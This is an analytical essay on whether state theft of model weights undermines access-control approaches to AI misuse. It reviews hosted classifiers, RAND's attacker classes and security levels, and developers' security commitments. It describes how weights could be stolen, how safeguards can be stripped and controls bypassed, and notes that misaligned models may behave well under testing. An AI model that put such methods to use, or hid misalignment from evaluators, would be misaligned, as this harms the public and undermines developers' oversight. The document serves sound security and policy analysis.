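# Whether state theft of model weights defeats the case for controlling AI misuse through access

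## Stating the claim and the objection

Discussions of catastrophic risk from advanced AI usually separate misuse from misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by developing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One common view is that misuse is easier to manage, because the company that built a dangerous model can decide who uses it and for what. The objection is that a government's hackers or agents might steal the model and use it without the company's permission.

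### Weights, hosting and access controls

The thief would want the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, software turns the words into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, picks a likely next fragment of text, and repeats. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about virology or breaking into networks. Developers store them as files, which an intruder can copy without disturbing the originals. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

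Most users of the strongest models have no access to the weights. The developer hosts the model, which means that it keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, receives requests over the internet and sends back answers. The developer can therefore check every request. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a plan for four layers of checks. Staff would vet customers who wanted looser safeguards, judging their trustworthiness and the benefits of their purpose. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot harmful material, would screen prompts and answers in real time. A slower monitoring system would review the traffic afterwards, using a model that needs little compute to pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. A response team would patch new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic uses the term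 "access controls" only for the vetting, but in the wider sense it covers all the means by which a developer decides who uses a model and for what, including identity checks and account bans.

Anthropic's release of one model under two names on June 9, 2026, showed how much of the protection lies outside the weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The two versions differ in their filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable's classifiers are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger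 one. The system card adds requests for work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier fires in the chat application, the next most capable Claude model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A programmer connecting directly gets a refusal by default.

According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such fallback, and in those sessions the public was in effect using Mythos 5. The company could also set the filters by topic. It planned a scheme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that the company kept the arrangement for the successor model.

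Those classifiers are not part of the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. The copy would still include the refusals the model learned in training, though further training can remove them.

Hosting a model also lets its developer revoke access. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. The contractors had never reached the weights, so they had no copy to use once the key stopped working. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely and later restored them. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a company's documentation, dates the suspension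 to June 12, three days after the launch, and attributes it to a US export-control directive. A directive to Anthropic could not have shut down a stolen copy in a foreign data centre.

### The argument from access

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind, sets out in full the strategy that relies on these controls. It plans for artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its approach to misuse is to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities. The tractability claim goes further by comparing misuse with misalignment. It holds that known methods, especially access controls, can keep catastrophic misuse low, while nobody has comparable methods for misalignment.

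1. Catastrophic misuse needs a highly capable model. With a weaker one, or none, the would-be attacker fails.
2. The developer controls every copy of such a model.
3. A developer in that position can refuse dangerous users, or detect them and cut them off before they do great harm.
4. So developers can keep catastrophic misuse low.

Shah and colleagues propose a measure for each premise. They test whether a model is capable enough to matter by giving it proxy tasks, since nobody can ethically have it help build a real pathogen. They argue that a model that does badly needs no special protection. They would secure the weights to keep copies under control, and use refusal training, monitoring and restrictions on who may use the model to deal with dangerous users. They would also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly. This last measure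 doesn't rely on controlling access, because it is meant to make attacks difficult even for someone who has the model.

Access controls now guard capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. In its system card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks that without its safeguards, the model could also significantly help well-resourced groups. The 2025 claim by Shah and colleagues that existing models added little to anyone's ability to cause severe harm is therefore out of date.

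Screening can be adequate even if models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* assumes that people can jailbreak models into almost anything, and asks how a company could manage catastrophic misuse anyway. Part of the answer must be that dangerous projects take time. A weapons programme or a hacking campaign involves many requests, which can form a suspicious pattern even when each looks harmless. This is one reason Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its most capable models. Screening of this kind does catch people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic detected and shut down operations tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, among others. The new filters on Fable 5 also held up fairly well before release. A bug bounty of more than 1,000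 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The best evidence against the premise about screening also comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used Claude without the blocking filters for biological weapons. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so during those months Anthropic was neither refusing nor detecting misuse through these filters. It later searched the transcripts and found no worrying misuse. The premise can therefore fail without a theft, though Anthropic could turn these filters back on, which it could not do for stolen weights.

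Some researchers dispute that misuse is the easier problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned general AI would pose catastrophic risks, but argue that aligned systems would also carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, because a model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things.

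Misalignment looks harder because the fault is in the model itself. A developer can shut out a dangerous user, but a misaligned model has the same fault whoever uses it, including vetted users and the developer's own staff. Anthropic relied on this when it launched Fable 5, which it expected to be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. Shah and colleagues trace the fault to two sources. In specification gaming, training rewards something other than what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an aim that fits the training data but departs from the intended one in new situations. Both are properties of the model, so in principle a developer could find them by examining the model alone. In practice, Shah and colleagues call misalignment an open problem of unknown difficulty, and a capable model with bad aims might behave well whenever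 it is tested. Recent evidence supports this worry. In a 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found, and called the field "unsettled science".

### Theft as a defeater

Philosophers call a consideration that removes the support for a conclusion a defeater. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), someone reasonably believes that a bowl marked "sugar" holds sugar, then tastes salt in the coffee. A defeater can itself be defeated, by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls a defeater-defeater. If a housemate admits salting the cup as a joke, the label is good evidence again.

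The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the conclusion false, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. If we conclude from a jar's label that it holds sugar, tasting salt rebuts the conclusion, and learning that the kitchen's labels are often wrong undercuts it. State theft is closer to undercutting. It removes a reason to expect that no catastrophe will follow, but it does not show that one will, since the thief may never attempt one.

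The objection attacks the premise that the developer controls every copy of the model. Dangerous uses may still need a capable model, and the filters may still work on everyone who passes through them, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker may get round many of their other measures. Anthropic goes further and describes the danger as a present one. In its system card for Mythos 5, it says that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not believe such states are prioritising the attempt, or that the risk is higher than for other generally available models.

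Good access controls may even make theft more likely. According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes. Stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get the model's abilities through ordinary access, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive.

Defeat also comes in degrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief may lose its good standing or only have it downgraded. If theft fully defeats the tractability claim, the conclusion loses its support, and access controls give no reason to expect catastrophic misuse to stay low. If the defeat is partial, the conclusion holds for some attackers and fails for others. A handful of states can avoid the filters and identity checks by stealing the weights, but an extremist cell that cannot break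 into a well-defended company still faces all of them.

If "every copy" is read strictly, a single stolen copy makes the premise false, and the argument as written fails. But the argument concludes only that catastrophic misuse stays low, which requires only the weaker premise that no copy reaches anyone who would use it for a catastrophe. A government that steals a model to help its own industry makes the strict premise false but not the weaker one. If that government then leaked, sold or published the weights, the weaker premise could fail too, because people whom the filters had been stopping would no longer need to go through them.

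Controls that stop only some actors can still remove most of the risk, depending on where the risk comes from. Suppose, with invented figures, that without controls 90% of the risk of catastrophic misuse came from groups too weak to steal a model and 10% from states that could. Controls that stopped all the weak groups and none of the states would cut the risk by 90%. If the shares were reversed, the same controls would cut it by only 10%, which is too little to count as keeping misuse low.

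Anyone judging the objection has five questions to answer. They come in this order because some answers make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **Can a state take the weights?** That depends on the state, on how hard it tries and on the protection it meets, which the research institute RAND grades by the class of attacker that each level should stop. If no state can do it, the developer's control of the copies holds and the objection fails.
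2. **Can it use them?** A file of numbers is no threat to anyone without the chips and engineers to run it.
3. **Is it an actor the controls were for?** If access controls exist to stop terrorists and lone attackers, a state outside their reach is a gap in something they never promised. If developers also meant to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, theft defeats the controls at their own task.
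4. **Would it have had the capability anyway?** A state that could build an equal model, or download one, gains little by stealing. This would be a defeater for the defeater: the theft would be real and the added risk slight.
5. **Can developers close the gap?** If known security methods would stop a state at a bearable cost, misuse remains a tractable problem on which the work is unfinished. If they would not, the tractability claim has to give up the states that can steal and use a model, or find some other way to restrain them.

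## Choosing the attacker and the security level to judge by

Google and Anthropic both use a scale from RAND to describe how well a developer should protect its weights. RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), defined five classes of attacker, estimated which methods of theft each class could carry out, and described five levels of protection to match. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the attacker classes unchanged when it extended the scheme from weights to research ideas. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from the scale's top level.

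### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
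| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Syndicates have major infrastructure but no access; insiders have few resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
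| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them access to systems near the weights. Nevo and colleagues put insiders and crime syndicates in one class, though the two have little in common, because defending against either costs about the same and many of the defences overlap.

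The classes describe operations, so an organisation can appear in more than one. Experienced hackers count as OC1 when they try the same trick on thousands of websites. An intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Whether a state could steal the weights therefore depends on how much it would put into the operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state can bribe an employee and combine the insider's access with its own resources.

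The single scale is a simplification. Real attackers vary independently in money, expertise, staff and existing access, and the classes are points on a continuum.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues collected possible attack vectors from published work and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists and six came from the security industry. The rest were specialists in insider threats and independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers.

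The team then looked for evidence that someone had used each method successfully against a real system. Where they found no public evidence, they still included a method if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several knew of real cases that had stayed secret. They ended up with 38 vectors in nine categories, which fall into five broader families:

- Fifteen are digital break-ins of a familiar kind, such as running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login or getting round the access control system.
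- Ten involve physical intrusion or unusual access to data and networks, from eavesdropping to an armed break-in.
- Five work through people, for example by bribery or extortion.
- Five are specific to AI. They include distillation, because RAND's scope covers imitating a model as well as copying its file.
- Three go through suppliers.

Strong defenses against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an employee or finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine.

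RAND's feasibility table scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scores divide the chance of success into bands of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Each estimate is for one operation against one target, which RAND assumed to be an average technology company with only basic protection, plus any particular defence that the vector exists to defeat. An operation succeeds if it contributes directly to stealing the weights, even if the attacker still has several obstacles left. The estimates also account for whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its costs and risks.

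One digital vector is finding and using an individual zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An amateur (OC1) has at most a 20% chance of doing this, a lone professional (OC2) has 20 to 40%, a crime syndicate (OC3) has 60 to 80%, and both kinds of state operation (OC4 and OC5) have more than 80%.

RAND's scores follow a different pattern for candidate placement, a human vector in which an attacker gets its own person hired. They are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. No class below the states has more than a 20% chance, while a standard state operation has 40 to 60% and a top-priority one has more than 80%. A company that prepares only for criminals must already expect some attackers to have a zero-day. It has much less reason to expect that a foreign intelligence service sent one of its new recruits, although its precautions against disgruntled employees would also help against such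 a recruit.

Nine vectors in the table score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state operation (RAND counts eight in its text). Six of the nine are physical or human methods, which means much of the difference between states and criminals lies outside hacking. States also have more of the capabilities that criminals have. For example, bulk access to zero-days, which lets an attacker get through several defences in a row, scores 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

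These numbers are all rough, because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores. The team discarded any claim that known cases contradicted, then settled on what it called a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. Some entries are hard to take literally. For example, military takeover gets a 2 for OC5, which would mean at least a one-in-five chance that a top-priority operation could succeed at this against an arbitrary technology company. Readers also can't multiply the scores to get the chance that a state would steal a given model, because the vectors are not independent and a frontier developer may be much better defended than the company RAND imagined.

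Nevo and colleagues warned that the scores might be too low, especially for states. Sophisticated intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts they spoke to said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little cost, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack make states look weaker than they are. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked the AI-specific attack vectors as ones that could change very quickly.

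### Five levels of protection

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that the experts thought a developer would need at a minimum. Each benchmark includes everything in the lower ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, commercial security products | None specified |
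| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Tightly restricted access, through software that makes copying harder; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme; test attacks by elite outside teams | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage; a hardware cap on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights during use; security staff with experience of intelligence agencies | 4 |
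| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely disconnected network for weights not in production use; mathematical verification of key hardware; very few trusted suppliers; protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence | 8 |

The team first assigned measures to security levels using the feasibility scores. A defence against a vector went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. The experts then adjusted the lists to account for how measures work together and for the need for a second defence if the first fails.

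SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, partly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, explained why this matters in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose a company is 98% confident in each of 50 employees and lets all of them read the weights. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could find 50 employees who deserved even that much confidence.

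From SL4 upwards, the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware to enforce the most important rules and has to build them into specialised hardware, such as a device that physically cannot send data out above a certain speed. The benchmarks also begin to interfere with ordinary work. At SL5, for example, even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room where the weights are.

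RAND's definitions are more cautious at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart most of the relevant operations, and an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. These are not measured failure rates, since RAND did not build and attack systems at each level. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expected to have to correct them.

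The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejected both views in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Known breaches show that standard industry practice does not stop the most capable states, but states have also failed to get some secrets they wanted.

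Experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Some considered egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, extremely useful and compatible with normal business. Others expected these limits to severely harm legitimate use without stopping a thief.

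RAND's time estimates follow the same divide between criminals and states. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought developers could carry out most of the report's urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. Those recommendations are largely SL2 and SL3 measures, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing access and starting an insider-threat programme. The list also includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure that keeps weights encrypted while a processor works on them, but they expected this to be harder.

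The team gave five years, or until about 2029, as an example of how long defences against the most capable attackers might take. It advised developers to start early on physical bandwidth limits, secure hardware for running models and completely isolated networks. Bandwidth limits are already part of SL4. By these two estimates, SL3 was about a year of determined work away, SL5 was perhaps five years away, and SL4 was somewhere in between, with some of its parts available much sooner than others.

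RAND also said that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. A commercial model has to answer requests from the internet, and no off-the-shelf product could protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. Developers would need new devices that hold the weights and run the model without letting the weights out. They would probably also need help from the national security community to put all of SL5 in place. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly concluded that some measures for protecting research ideas at the top two levels might be out of reach without government help.

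### Which level for which capability

Nevo and colleagues left open which models need which security level. That depends on how much harm someone could do with a model, and on whether the people most likely to do that harm could also steal the model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly. It adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures, and recommends a minimum level for each of several dangerous capabilities. For models that could help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft.

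Google recommends the same level for models that would greatly assist cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal one, but expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to reduce the damage. Stronger security would also slow innovation, and Google thinks the extra protection probably doesn't justify that. It reasons similarly about models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

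Google recommends higher security levels for models that can speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for a model that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly develop much more powerful systems, so the theft could lead to every other dangerous capability on the list.

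The recommendations let Google accept weaker security if its protection at least matches what other developers give similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. Google also says that its actual security may often exceed these minimums. But Security Level 2+ is not designed to stop a state, so a developer could follow Google's advice on biological and cyber capabilities exactly and still be vulnerable to the theft the objection describes.

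Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for protection against states earlier, at least for biology. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations begin with models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, as Anthropic believes Mythos 5 could. Developers of these models should show that individuals and fairly small teams would not become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft.

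The next threshold is a model that could replace the few specialists who know how to develop novel chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. Anthropic thinks developers of such a model would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. It recommends about the same for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. At that point, developers should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make even groups backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

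Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not commit unconditionally to SL4. Google attaches a similar condition to its highest recommendation, saying the whole frontier AI field must adopt it.

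### Routine operations and top priorities

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters more to the argument about theft than the other steps do, because it changes what a state has to decide before it can steal a model.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that such a state sees these as the "quantity-over-quality" version of its work. The state cares about the goal, but being caught is not a disaster. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's regular army and OC5 to its special forces. Only a handful of operations are run at OC5 level, with perhaps a hundred times the budget. For most countries, OC4 is the best they can do.

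If a developer's protection is below SL4, stealing its weights can be routine. Many countries have intelligence services that could attempt it without a head of government deciding that the model is worth an extraordinary effort. Working SL4 protection would stop most of these attempts. Only the few states that can mount OC5 operations could still steal the weights, and they would have to prioritize the theft over nearly all their other intelligence targets. The objection would then depend on what those few governments choose to do.

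SL4 would not stop every routine attempt, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that it defeats 95% of standard state operations and that states make ten independent attempts on the same developer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 40%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed attack may alert the defenders or teach the attacker something. But a state with the capacity for a hundred operations a year can try again after a failure.

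A state's priorities also depend on what the model can do. A model that helps with hacking or known weapons may never become one of a government's top few targets. A model that can automate AI research is much more likely to become one, and Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for it. Anthropic's recommendation explicitly covers groups backed by top-tier states, but RAND defined SL4 by the standard operations of such states. A state that made the theft a top priority would be an OC5 attacker, against which SL4 gives no assurance. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

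The security level to judge by therefore depends on the model. SL4 is a reasonable test for a model that a state would like to have but would not change its intelligence priorities to get. If a model could shift the balance of power between states, we can assume the developer controls every copy only at SL5. Even this standard assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, as most of RAND's analysis does. RAND warned that weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations.

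## Measuring how far current protection falls short

Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet protect model weights from well-placed insiders or from state hackers who combine newly discovered software flaws. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but that is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to notice a theft.

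### Who Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale separate from RAND's despite the similar numbers. It put the third level, ASL-3, into effect in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out. One part of the standard covers misuse of the model through Anthropic's own service, and the other covers theft, requiring Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

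The policy lists the attackers it has in mind. The last column of the table compares them with RAND's scale.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover them? | RAND level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | Yes | SL3 or lower |
| States using broad methods not aimed at Anthropic | Yes | SL3 or lower |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | Yes | SL3 |
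| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 if they act alone, SL4 or SL5 if a state helps them |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | SL4 or SL5 |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |

Anthropic calls the employees in the fourth row "sophisticated insiders" because of their position, regardless of their skill. Even a mediocre engineer qualifies if they have standing access to the weights, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department is classed as a "basic" insider.

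In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed this part of the policy. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a narrow group of employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it called a minor revision.

The amendment left ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 in one respect. SL3 should stop an insider who has significant access but no state backing, and ASL-3 does not commit Anthropic to stopping one. Anthropic has defences against such insiders, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, but it no longer has to show that those defences are good enough.

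Anthropic's reason for leaving out states has also changed. In 2025 the policy excluded them because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. On that reasoning, a state that stole Opus 4 would be hardly more dangerous than before. However, Anthropic had already added a capability threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

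Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a different reason, which is that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This describes Anthropic's defences and gives no assurance that a theft would be harmless. The earlier reason has also become harder to rely on, since Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups make chemical or biological weapons.

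### What a thief would have to get past

The February report describes ten of Anthropic's main security controls. A hacker who began with an employee's login would run into most of them.

A fake login page would probably fail, because employees log in with a physical key that works only with the genuine site. Malware would have trouble running on an employee's laptop, because the laptop accepts only approved software. A stolen login session should be useless on the hacker's own computer, because only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to the systems containing the weights, and those systems reject sensitive commands from outside approved networks. Privileged cloud accounts also have to authenticate again every hour.

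The hacker might instead break into a less important system and try to work inwards. Anthropic divides its network to make this difficult, and a second employee has to approve any request for the weights. If the hacker reached the weights, cloud rules would block attempts to save a copy outside Anthropic's perimeter. A limit on outbound data would slow any attempt to send the weights over the network, and a central system would monitor for unusual activity.

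The egress limit works because the weights are large. Anthropic describes them as several terabytes. Sending two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but about 185 days at one megabit per second, so a low enough limit would give the company months to notice an intruder. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental, and said it expected to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult.

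These controls should stop many criminals, and Anthropic had introduced more than 100 others with ASL-3. But a state can get around most of them. Even if a laptop runs only approved software, an attacker can get in through an unknown flaw in one of the approved programs. The two-person rule is much less useful if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if both people work for the same foreign intelligence service. A state could also tamper with software or equipment before Anthropic receives it, or get someone it has recruited hired there.

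The ten controls also leave out much of what RAND wants at SL4. For example, none of them encrypts the weights while a processor is using them. Anthropic describes its egress limits as network-level restrictions, while RAND calls for a cap built into hardware, which an intruder could not lift by taking over the software. Anthropic presents the ten as notable examples, so it may have other protections it has not described.

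Exceptions to security controls also weaken protection. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Its August 2026 report has the same ten controls with caveats on six of them, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, but Anthropic redacted the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one control, the two-person rule. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the caveats are trivial or would let a thief in.

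Anthropic is blunter about states in its August report, where it places sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days outside the scope of ASL-3 and says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently has security that would stop them. The admission is good evidence about Anthropic's own security, because the company had commercial reasons not to make it. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and looks better if none of them has solved the problem.

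Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security, which gives attackers more places to look. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so they attract more capable thieves before it is ready for them. And as Anthropic closes other ways to get at a model's abilities, theft becomes more attractive. War on the Rocks (2025) similarly argued that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while the leading models improve within months.

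### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic offers its models through its own service and also runs them on other companies' computers. The February report lists Opus 4.6 as available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some employees of those companies can physically reach machines that process the weights, and it is unclear from the policy which row of the table these employees belong in.

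A critic raised this in an online exchange with Anthropic staff, arguing that "insiders" can only mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. A rogue team at a cloud company would therefore be an outside attacker engaged in corporate espionage, which Anthropic promises to stop under ASL-3. The critic also argued that the exclusion for about ten extremely well-resourced groups would not apply, because people who already run the machines would not need a new chain of zero-days, and because there must be many more than ten such groups if Amazon and Google count.

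The replies from Anthropic's side differed. One said that the policy did not cover the threat the critic described, and that the May 2025 amendment made this clear. Another said that the policy covered partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. Its writer believed that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees, but admitted not knowing all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

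Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners to have security equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, more than one reviewer for code, and approval before anyone gets access. If partners follow these rules, a lone technician at a data centre would face many of the same obstacles as an Anthropic engineer.

The dispute matters for whether Anthropic is keeping its own promise. It matters less for state theft, because ASL-3 excludes state operations aimed at Anthropic, whether the state recruits someone at Anthropic or at Amazon. The cloud arrangement does increase the number of people a foreign service could approach. Anthropic chooses and vets its own staff, but it has to rely largely on its partners to do the same for theirs.

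### What other developers disclose

Anthropic is one of several companies that have published a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The policies describe how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do about them, including through information security.

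A policy of this kind sets out what a company intends to do once its models reach some level of capability, not how well it protects its weights now. Google's framework, for instance, recommends minimum security levels, but an outsider cannot tell from these whether Google's actual security exceeds them or would stop a state from stealing the weights.

### The outside ratings

Outsiders worried about security at the leading companies well before 2026. The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found some top labs badly protected against espionage.

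In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalled that the team had two part-time members in 2022. By May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, just within the company's target of 5 to 10%. The speaker still thought the industry was not on course to protect itself from states.

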